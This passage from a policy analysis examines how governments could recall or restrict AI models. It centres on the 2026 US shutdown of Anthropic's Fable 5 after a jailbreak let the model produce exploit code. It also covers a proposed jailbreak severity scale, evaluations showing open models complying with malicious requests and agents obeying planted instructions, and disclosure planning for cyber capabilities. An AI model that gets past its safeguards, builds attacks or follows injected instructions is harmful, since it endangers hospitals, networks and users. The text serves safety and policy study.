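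If a company reports nothing or refuses to act, the agency has to make its own case. NHTSA can investigate, hear the carmaker's side and order a recall, but if the carmaker refuses, the government must ask a federal court to enforce the order. The CPSC must hold a formal hearing before it can order a recall. It began a case in August 2012 against Zen Magnets, whose small, powerful magnets can tear a child's intestines, and issued its order in October 2017. But the CPSC can go straight to court if a danger is imminent, and most companies agree to a recall long before a hearing.

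The company then repairs the product, replaces it or refunds the price. The repair can be a software update. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and sent the cars an update over the air. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

Carmakers must write to every owner, normally within 60 days of telling NHTSA about a defect, and NHTSA publishes their reports. The CPSC has less freedom to publish, because Congress wanted to protect companies from unfair publicity. It must usually give a company 15 days' notice before publishing information that identifies the company, and it normally can't release a company's own hazard report until the company and the agency agree on a remedy or the agency starts a case. When the CPSC warned parents about Peloton's treadmill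 in April 2021, the company called the warning misleading. It recalled the machine 18 days later and apologised.

### Which steps fail for a model

Under the CPSC's regulations, a kitchen knife's sharpness isn't a defect, even though the blade can seriously injure someone, because a blunt knife would be useless. A model's skill at finding security holes is much like that sharpness. A jailbreak is closer to a safety cover that comes off when it shouldn't, so recall law suits jailbreaks better than it suits the skill itself.

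| Step | Jailbreak | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Report a defect | The developer can see that a safeguard failed | Customers may be paying for the same skill |
| Meet the deadline | The clock can start when the developer confirms the trick | The evidence is a success rate, so the starting point is open to dispute |
| Prove the danger | Testers repeat the trick | Testers must show how much the model adds to what attackers already have |
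| Repair | A better filter or more training | Usually none |
| Replace or refund | An older model can stand in | An older model can stand in, if it lacks the skill |
| Tell the public | Fairly safe once the filter works | A warning may lead attackers to the model |

The consumer law's second ground for reporting, an unreasonable risk, doesn't require a defect. A recall law for models could use the same ground, but someone would have to weigh a model's danger against its usefulness, as the CPSC does with a knife.

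A refund also protects the buyer rather than the people a dangerous model could harm. The owner of a faulty car is usually at risk herself, so she has a reason to have it repaired. A customer using a model to attack a hospital would not return it for a refund, and the hospital would get nothing from the offer because it never bought the model.

A model is easier to recall than a car in one respect. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone within hours, whereas many car owners never respond to a recall notice.

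### The European Union's power

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk, but only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. A request for withdrawal need only be necessary and appropriate. Although the article calls this a request, a company that ignores it can face the same fines as one that fails to report a serious incident.

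Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Under procedural rights taken from the Union's product-safety rules, officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. The independent experts who advise the AI Office can prompt an investigation by warning it about a model.

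The Commission could first enforce these rules against general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about seven weeks after the American government acted against Fable 5.

### Fable 5, from release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had used, while Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that nobody objected.

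Amazon's researchers then got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called officials including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called. The government may have prompted Amazon to act. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

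Officials and Anthropic talked on Friday, and President Trump approved a ban on foreign use. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic could apply for licences through the Commerce Department's online portal and faced civil and criminal penalties for disobeying. The requirement would last until the department sent another letter.

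Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about ten that night, a little over three days after its release.

Lutnick lifted the ban in stages. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic (Mayer Brown, 2026). That letter did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, which had been offline for 18 days according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained available only to a group of approved American organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

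The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. Officials seem to have trusted a short list of known users more than Fable 5's filters.

### The officials' account

The claim that Anthropic refused to act came from the White House side, in a post on X by David Sacks on Saturday 13 June, not from the Commerce Department's letter. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his description of the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks added that the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

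Unnamed officials gave similar accounts. Some told Politico the order was a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation, and one told Axios that officials had spent early Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and said a pause or a fix would have prevented the order. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness".

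Officials may also have been worried about China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had gained unauthorised access, but it was unclear how officials had learned this or what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

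### Anthropic's account

A source close to Anthropic said that the government called at one o'clock on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. Fortune (2026), also citing a source familiar with Anthropic, reported that the government had never before suggested it saw Fable 5 as such a threat. The two sides also disagree about how quickly the company responded. Some officials were frustrated that they could not reach Amodei immediately, while a source close to Anthropic told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that the company responded within 15 minutes and Amodei was on the line within an hour.

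That evening Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and it called the finding narrow because the vulnerabilities were minor, already known, and discoverable by other public models without a jailbreak. It added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of dangerous abilities at once. It argued that applying the government's standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release.

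Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, repeated the comparison with other models in more detail. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration as Fable 5.

### Who was right about the danger

On the technical question, the public evidence favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had obtained ordinary help of the sort defenders need. Anthropic chose to give her the report, but the *Journal* also reported that independent researchers found Amazon had not fully jailbroken the model or used it to write attack code. More than 80 security executives and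 experts asked Lutnick to lift the order, though some presumably wanted the model back for their own work.

Even so, the government's alarm had some basis, because officials had heard that someone got past Fable 5's filters. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, so that a trick that gets past them is still some distance from anything harmful. It calls this the safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got past the filters but stopped well short of anything harmful.

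Officials could not tell from a telephone call how close the model's behavior was to the line between acceptable and dangerous, and Anthropic had drawn that line itself. Anthropic's argument was strong only if the same trick would not also work on more dangerous requests, which takes testing to establish. Neither side could do that testing on Friday afternoon in the 90 minutes available.

The charge of refusal is harder to settle. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* cites a Reuters report that Amodei told officials the problem was limited and specific. The models were still running when the letter arrived, so he evidently did not pull them within the 90 minutes. That is consistent with Sacks's version, but also with Amodei having asked for the evidence before switching off a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic wrote in its 30 June account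 that it had moved quickly to fix the bypass, but it did not respond to the charge.

### The new filter and the promises

Anthropic trained the new classifier with the government's help, and it blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The company did not publish a rate for the extra false alarms, and users had already complained that the first version was too strict.

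The 99% figure covers a single technique and does not measure how well the filter would handle a new one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, so a government that demanded a perfect fix before lifting an order would probably never lift it.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had shut down a model whose original safeguards its own experts rated highly. Outsiders could not confirm this with CAISI, because officials had told it that same month to stop publishing its assessments.

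Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas related to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
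- The company will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials, and let them test the new safeguards.
- It will show officials its reports on hostile users before publishing them, and join the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws that the President's June order created.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common voluntary standard for the industry.

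These promises would give officials information sooner, but it isn't clear that they would have prevented the dispute. Anthropic had already worked with the American government and UK AISI on attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but the two sides had not agreed on how bad a jailbreak has to be to warrant action.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to fill that gap. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. On 30 June the proposal had four criteria. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic turned them into a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with five levels from CJS-0, which needs no urgent response, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several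 times as serious as the one below.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

1. How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools he already has?
2. How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
3. How little effort does it take to turn the trick into a working attack?
4. How easily could an attacker get hold of the trick?

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak exposes a basic capability that would take a long time to patch, which is the situation someone with a capability finding faces.

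A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything Amazon had reported, so the finding that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would apparently have been rated CJS-0. That rating may well be right, but a company whose product had just been banned wrote the first draft of the scale, and other developers with similar products are helping to revise it, so an independent body should at least choose the comparison models.

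A jailbreak's score on the first question can also fall over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw found in widely used software in 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that December would have scored high, but the same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for a single bug but less sense for a general skill at breaking into networks, since each new model with the skill would make a jailbreak of the others look less serious, even though the networks would be no safer.

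On the fourth question, a technique that a trusted reporter has kept confidential scores zero, and a public one scores the maximum. This is useful to finders because it would give a developer a reason to persuade them to stay quiet. Anthropic described the scale as an early draft and asked for criticism. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

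If the scale had existed on 11 June, Jassy and Bessent could have argued about a number. But the draft covers how developers should respond and leaves open the threshold for government action, so the number would not have determined what Bessent should do.

### Export control as a substitute for a recall

Lutnick's letter is an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS, Commerce's export-control office, tell one company privately that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule for comment. Commerce had regularly used such letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. An "is informed" letter differs from a recall in several ways.

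| | US recall law | EU Article 93 | Fable 5 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed if the company resists | Months or years, faster through a court in an emergency | At least ten working days, unless urgent | About a day after Amazon's call |
| Evidence | The agency's investigation, then a hearing or a court case | The Commission can evaluate the model | Amazon's report and an evaluation the government has not published |
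| Reasons | In a public order | Exact grounds, given to the company | No specific reasons in the letter |
| Appeal | Federal courts | EU courts | Mainly inside the Commerce Department |
| Who is covered | Everyone who has the product | Users in the European Union | Foreign nationals on paper, everyone in practice |

The order's main advantage is speed. If Amazon had found a way to use Fable 5 to attack power companies, a procedure like the one against Zen Magnets would have been too slow to help. Even the European minimum of ten working days, counted from 12 June, would have lasted until 26 June.

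The government had less to offer on evidence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. S&P Global (2026) also reports that he said other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally have a say in licence applications. He may be right about the procedure, but a review would have let somebody outside Commerce ask whether other models could do the same thing.

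The lack of stated reasons hurt both sides. Anthropic had to guess which report had prompted the order, so it could not be sure what would satisfy the government. Officials left Sacks to explain the decision on social media a day later. Some details had to stay secret, as with any jailbreak, but not from Anthropic, which already knew how its model worked and was the only party that could fix it.

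Challenging the order would have been difficult. The 2018 law behind the export rules exempts most decisions made under it from the statute that people normally use to challenge agencies in court. A company can appeal to the department's under secretary, but his superior had signed the letter, and an appeal does not suspend the order unless the under secretary agrees to a stay. Courts can still consider whether an agency has exceeded its powers, and a company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later.

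The order's legal basis was open to question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, yet covered every foreign national. It also doubts that letting someone query a model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives its code or parameters. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's skill by training on its answers. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the text of the letter was public, thought the authority plausible. But he noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

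Scope is the worst fit for export control. The order restricted access by nationality, but a jailbreak works for anyone. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 with the same flaw, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not have worked on the repair. The shutdown matched the scope of the supposed danger only because the company could not obey the order as written. The R Street Institute argues more generally that export controls need a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of numbered machines, which a stream of text lacks.

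The ban also cut off people who were using the model well. British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. Businesses that had built it into their software had to find every tool that called it, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned at the time. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe concluded that when other people control infrastructure, they can unplug it. A foreign government that fears another shutdown may prefer a weaker model that Washington cannot switch off.

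Finally, the order affects what finders and developers will tell the government. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler told the committee in reply that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't use the voluntary testing process. That knowledge may well bring companies in, but the order may also lead them to avoid recording inconvenient test results, since Anthropic lost its main product for 18 days over one report of a jailbreak, passed on by a business partner.

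### What a withdrawal power would need

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write such a process into law. The hardest part is that weak evidence may justify acting quickly without justifying continued action.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials hear of a jailbreak and think there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If it is, each day the model stays online causes $200 million of harm on average. Taking the model offline costs its users $8 million a day. Leaving it online has an expected cost of $20 million a day, so officials should withdraw it. Three days later, testers report that older models can do what the jailbroken model does, and the chance of danger falls to 2%. The expected cost of leaving the model online falls to $4 million a day, so officials should restore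 it.

The government should be able to issue an emergency order quickly, and the order should expire soon unless renewed. American courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. A 14-day order against Fable 5 would have expired on 26 June, and to renew it the Commerce Department would have had to show an independent judge, perhaps in a closed hearing, what its testers had found. An emergency order should apply to all users except vetted defenders and whoever is repairing the model. The developer should get the reasons in writing on the first day.

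An order prompted by a jailbreak can end when the filter works. An order prompted by a dangerous capability has no similar end point, so officials could be tempted to renew it indefinitely, or to end it once a filter blocks the latest jailbreak. They could instead replace the emergency order with limits on who may use the model, and lift those limits once the safeguards pass the outside test already proposed for containment. Until then, the government should have to justify the limits again every few months, and the developer should be able to contest them each time.

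## Capabilities in open-weight models and in several developers' models

An order to withdraw a model works because the developer runs the model and can switch it off. Once the developer has published the model's weights, the files of parameters that make it up, an order does not affect the copies other people have already made. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer then permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve the safeguards, choose the users or withdraw the model.

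A leak can have the same effect. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating and hobbyists were soon running them on laptops.

### After the weights are out

A government that learns of a dangerous capability in an open model can ask hosting sites to remove the model. Many people get open models from Hugging Face, an American company, so removal there would keep some new users from getting the model. It would not affect copies people already have, and Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope host many of the same models. American officials would also have little legal basis for requiring removal. The Commerce Department's first export controls on model weights, issued in January 2025, exempted published weights, and the department abandoned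 the whole rule four months later.

Cloud companies may be a better place to act. GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes running the previous model at one byte per parameter. At that setting, GLM-5.3 would need about 320 gigabytes of memory, more than two Nvidia H200 server chips have combined. A criminal without that equipment has to rent it or pay a company that hosts the model, and either provider can look for abuse. This obstacle shrinks with time, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year.

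Defenders can run an open model too, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Hospitals' slower response is a good reason to warn them early. A government gains little by keeping quiet about a cyber capability in an open model, since any attacker can test the model themselves.

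A government can also press software makers to ship repairs faster. Mozilla publishes some Firefox repairs in the browser's open code before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla can shorten the time between publishing a repair and shipping it, even though nobody can recall GLM-5.3.

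### How far open models trail closed ones

Few remedies still work after a model's weights are released, so it matters how long defenders have before an open model matches the best closed one. Researchers measured this lag several times in 2026 and got estimates of four to eight months.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This standard is lenient, because Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in just 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

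Epoch thinks the true gap may be wider still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the post also warns that open models can look further behind than they are when people test them through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

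UK AISI measured only cyber skills. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks of graded difficulty, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. It also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer tests. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so their real lag may be slightly shorter than measured.

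CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in five areas, including cybersecurity. It compared models by estimating their ability from the questions each answered correctly, and placed DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the American frontier.

| Measurement | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best one available each day | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
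| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, including cyber | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

How far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro appears depends heavily on the test. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek published, it was about two months behind. On UK AISI's separate cyber tasks it matched a model five months older, and on the simulated network it did worse than a model seven months older. CAISI's eight-month estimate is the least open to manipulation, because CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results and included some that no developer could have trained on. But that estimate covers mathematics and science as well as hacking, so the cyber rows are a better guide for someone with a cyber finding.

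These figures also leave out price. A full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Anthropic's models, although the DeepSeek model would usually stall earlier in the attack.

The lag runs from a model's public release to the release of an open equivalent, so a tester who finds a capability before release has some extra time. If she finds it in January and the developer releases the model in March, a lag of four to seven months means an open equivalent would appear between July and October. The calculation of how long silence should last used lags of four and seven months, and Epoch's October figure supports the longer one.

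### What Washington published about Chinese models

CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement. It downloaded the DeepSeek and Z.ai weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so neither company could withdraw access. In his July 2025 AI Action Plan, President Trump also directed CAISI to publish its evaluations of leading Chinese models.

NIST published the first, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found DeepSeek behind on nearly all. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) built on that model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey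 malicious instructions that an attacker had planted where the agents would encounter them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that the report called the Chinese models "adversary AI".

The finding about planted instructions was the most useful, because a company planning to build an agent on DeepSeek's model could choose another one. The jailbreak rate matters less for an open model, since anyone with the weights can remove its refusals.

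DeepSeek kept releasing models with unrestricted weights after the announcement, with V3.2 in December 2025 and V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI published its evaluation of V4 Pro a week after that model's release. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and the first report, but those downloads came before the warning, so they don't indicate whether it deterred anyone later.

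Both reports mainly said that a rival's product was weak, which a government is usually happy to announce, so they are poor evidence of how it would handle a dangerous strength. The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is somewhat better evidence. CAISI found that the model refused openly malicious requests but refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open model when Z.ai released it. These findings are useful to a hospital's security staff, but also to a criminal gang choosing which model to download.

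This assessment appeared about a month after officials told CAISI to stop publishing, so the halt evidently still allowed assessments of Chinese open models. Publishing these is easier to defend because CAISI had no developer's confidential information to protect. But as a result, the public learns much more about models that nobody can withdraw than about American models whose developers could still change them.

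### The weeks before release

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, offered its Kimi K3 model as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. For those 11 days, outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still decide against publishing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested it during that time and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, according to Callahan's *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (2026).

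TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that testers found the safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting to build attacks. Moonshot published the weights anyway. Another result helps explain that decision. On 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 on average. The testers had not found a capability that matched the strongest models, and a warning about safeguards matters little to a company about to release a model's weights, because anyone can then remove the safeguards.

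Z.ai was more cautious three weeks later. On 14 August it warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It let vetted security partners evaluate the model in the meantime.

The Hugging Face page *GLM-5.3* attributes all of the model's improvements over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and reports that its cyber skills grew faster than Z.ai expected. Before release, Z.ai could in principle have published a version from partway through that training instead, or repeated the training with less practice at attacks, but it no longer has those options. The two-week delay was too short for much retraining. Volunteers took about that long on average to patch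 one serious bug from Project Glasswing, so the delay gave defenders a small head start but left the capability in place.

Governments cannot count on even those two weeks. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly does not cover open models so far, although testing before release matters most for them. Officials could ask developers to offer each strong model as an online service first and wait 60 days before publishing the weights. Moonshot and Z.ai already stagger their releases this way, so the request would lengthen an existing delay. A company in Beijing could refuse, but it would have to do so publicly.

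### Telling one developer and not the others

When several companies' closed models share a capability, a finder who tells only one company also gives it an advantage over the rest. That company can quietly build a filter, advertise at launch that its product blocks the attack, and let rivals take the blame when the news comes out. A government that acts on a report about one company can also distort the market. For example, one government forced Fable 5 offline although, by Anthropic's account, rival models could produce the same results.

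Researchers who asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that affected several developers often had to report it to each one separately. Few AI researchers knew about the coordinators that people use when they find flaws in software.

#### How software makers share a secret

When a flaw affects many companies' products, the first company to ship a patch may reveal the flaw to attackers, who can use it against the other products. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, therefore wrote guidelines for disclosure among many parties. The guidelines advise companies to build relationships before a crisis, bring in a coordinator when the group becomes hard to manage, and prepare for the flaw to leak early.

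The CERT Coordination Center went further in 2022 with Vultron, a protocol that Allen Householder designed to let different organisations' systems handle the same case together. It tracks how far each participant has got with the report, whether an embargo is in force, and the status of the flaw. New participants should accept the embargo before receiving any details. Like other embargoes, this one should end early if there is a leak or an attack.

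Vultron describes the state of a flaw with six yes-or-no facts: whether the vendor knows about it, whether a fix is ready, whether users have installed the fix, whether the public knows, whether an exploit is public, and whether attacks have begun. The first three must happen in order, which allows four combinations, and the last three can happen in any combination, which allows eight, so there are 32 possible states. If a dangerous capability has no fix, the second and third facts never become true. That leaves 16 states, and none of them is the one the process aims for. The rules for invitations and leaks still work, but the participants need another reason to stop, such as the tests for containment proposed earlier.

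The embargo hardly suits open-weight models. It is supposed to end when an exploit becomes public, and published weights are close to a public exploit for anyone who knows what to ask the model.

#### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. The last category covers the kind of finding that the software channels are not equipped to handle.

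Under the agreement, a member whose tests show that its model gives real help with a pathogen can tell the other five what to test for before any of them launches a similar model. But the forum announced no deadline for sharing and did not publish the agreement's text, so outsiders cannot tell whether members are required to report such findings.

Antitrust law limits how companies can act on the test results they share. American regulators said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, because it differs from sharing prices or business plans. By the same reasoning, describing a dangerous test result to other companies should be fairly safe, but agreeing to act on it is riskier. If one company says it will delay its launch until June provided the others do, that looks like competitors agreeing to restrict supply. An official's informal approval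 would not necessarily protect them, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not rely on the tacit approval of government staff. Each company can safely decide on its own to wait, and Congress could exempt joint delays that an agency had ordered.

The forum's membership is also limited. xAI did not sign the agreement, and neither did any Chinese developer, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Independent evaluators and university researchers are not members either, so they have to persuade a member to pass on their findings.

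### Three closed models and one open one

In its July tests, CAISI measured how far models could get in turning known browser flaws into attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 21%. A finder can therefore expect several models to have the same skill at different strengths.

Suppose she finds that three companies' closed models can each take over a hospital network, and that an open model can do it less often. The figures here are invented. If attackers learn of this, they will cause $15 million of harm a day through the closed models until the developers install new filters, which the developers can do within ten days of hearing about the finding. Attackers will also cause harm through the open model, starting at $5 million a day and falling steadily to zero over the 60 days that hospitals and their software suppliers need for repairs. The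 table gives a sensible order of notification and the harm that would follow if the finding leaked on each day.

| Day | Whom she or the institute tells | What they do | Cost of a leak that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A government testing institute | Repeats the test on all four models | $300 million |
| 5 | The three closed developers, in the same hour | Build filters | $300 million |
| 15 | Hospitals and their software suppliers | Begin repairs | $150 million |
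| 45 | Nobody new | Repairs are half done | About $38 million |
| 75 | The public and the open model's developer | Check that the repairs worked | None, if the repairs are complete |

The institute should be told first because it sells no model and can check the result without favouring anyone. It can also act as the clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. Each developer should get the same message with only its own score, so that none learns how it compares with its rivals. If all three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, they can then share test methods through it.

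If she also tells the hospitals on day 5, and there are 50 of them, each with a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. A leak before the filters are ready costs an extra $150 million, so telling the hospitals early has an expected cost of up to about $60 million. Waiting ten days also has a cost, because some attackers may already have noticed what the open model can do. If the chance of that is 20%, the expected cost of the delay is 20% of $50 million, or $10 million. On these numbers, she should tell the few people who can act within days before the many who need months.

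The order reverses if attackers are plainly using the open model already. Its $5 million a day is then real, and the finder should tell the developers and hospitals together, because attackers would learn little about the open model from a leak. Either way, the notice to hospitals should list the repairs without naming the models that prompted them, since a hospital doesn't need a model's name to disconnect an old server.

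The open model's developer comes last in the table because it can do nothing about copies people already have, and telling it early adds another possible source of leaks. If the company is about to publish a stronger version, though, it should be told on day 5, along with the closed developers, because only it can withhold the new weights.
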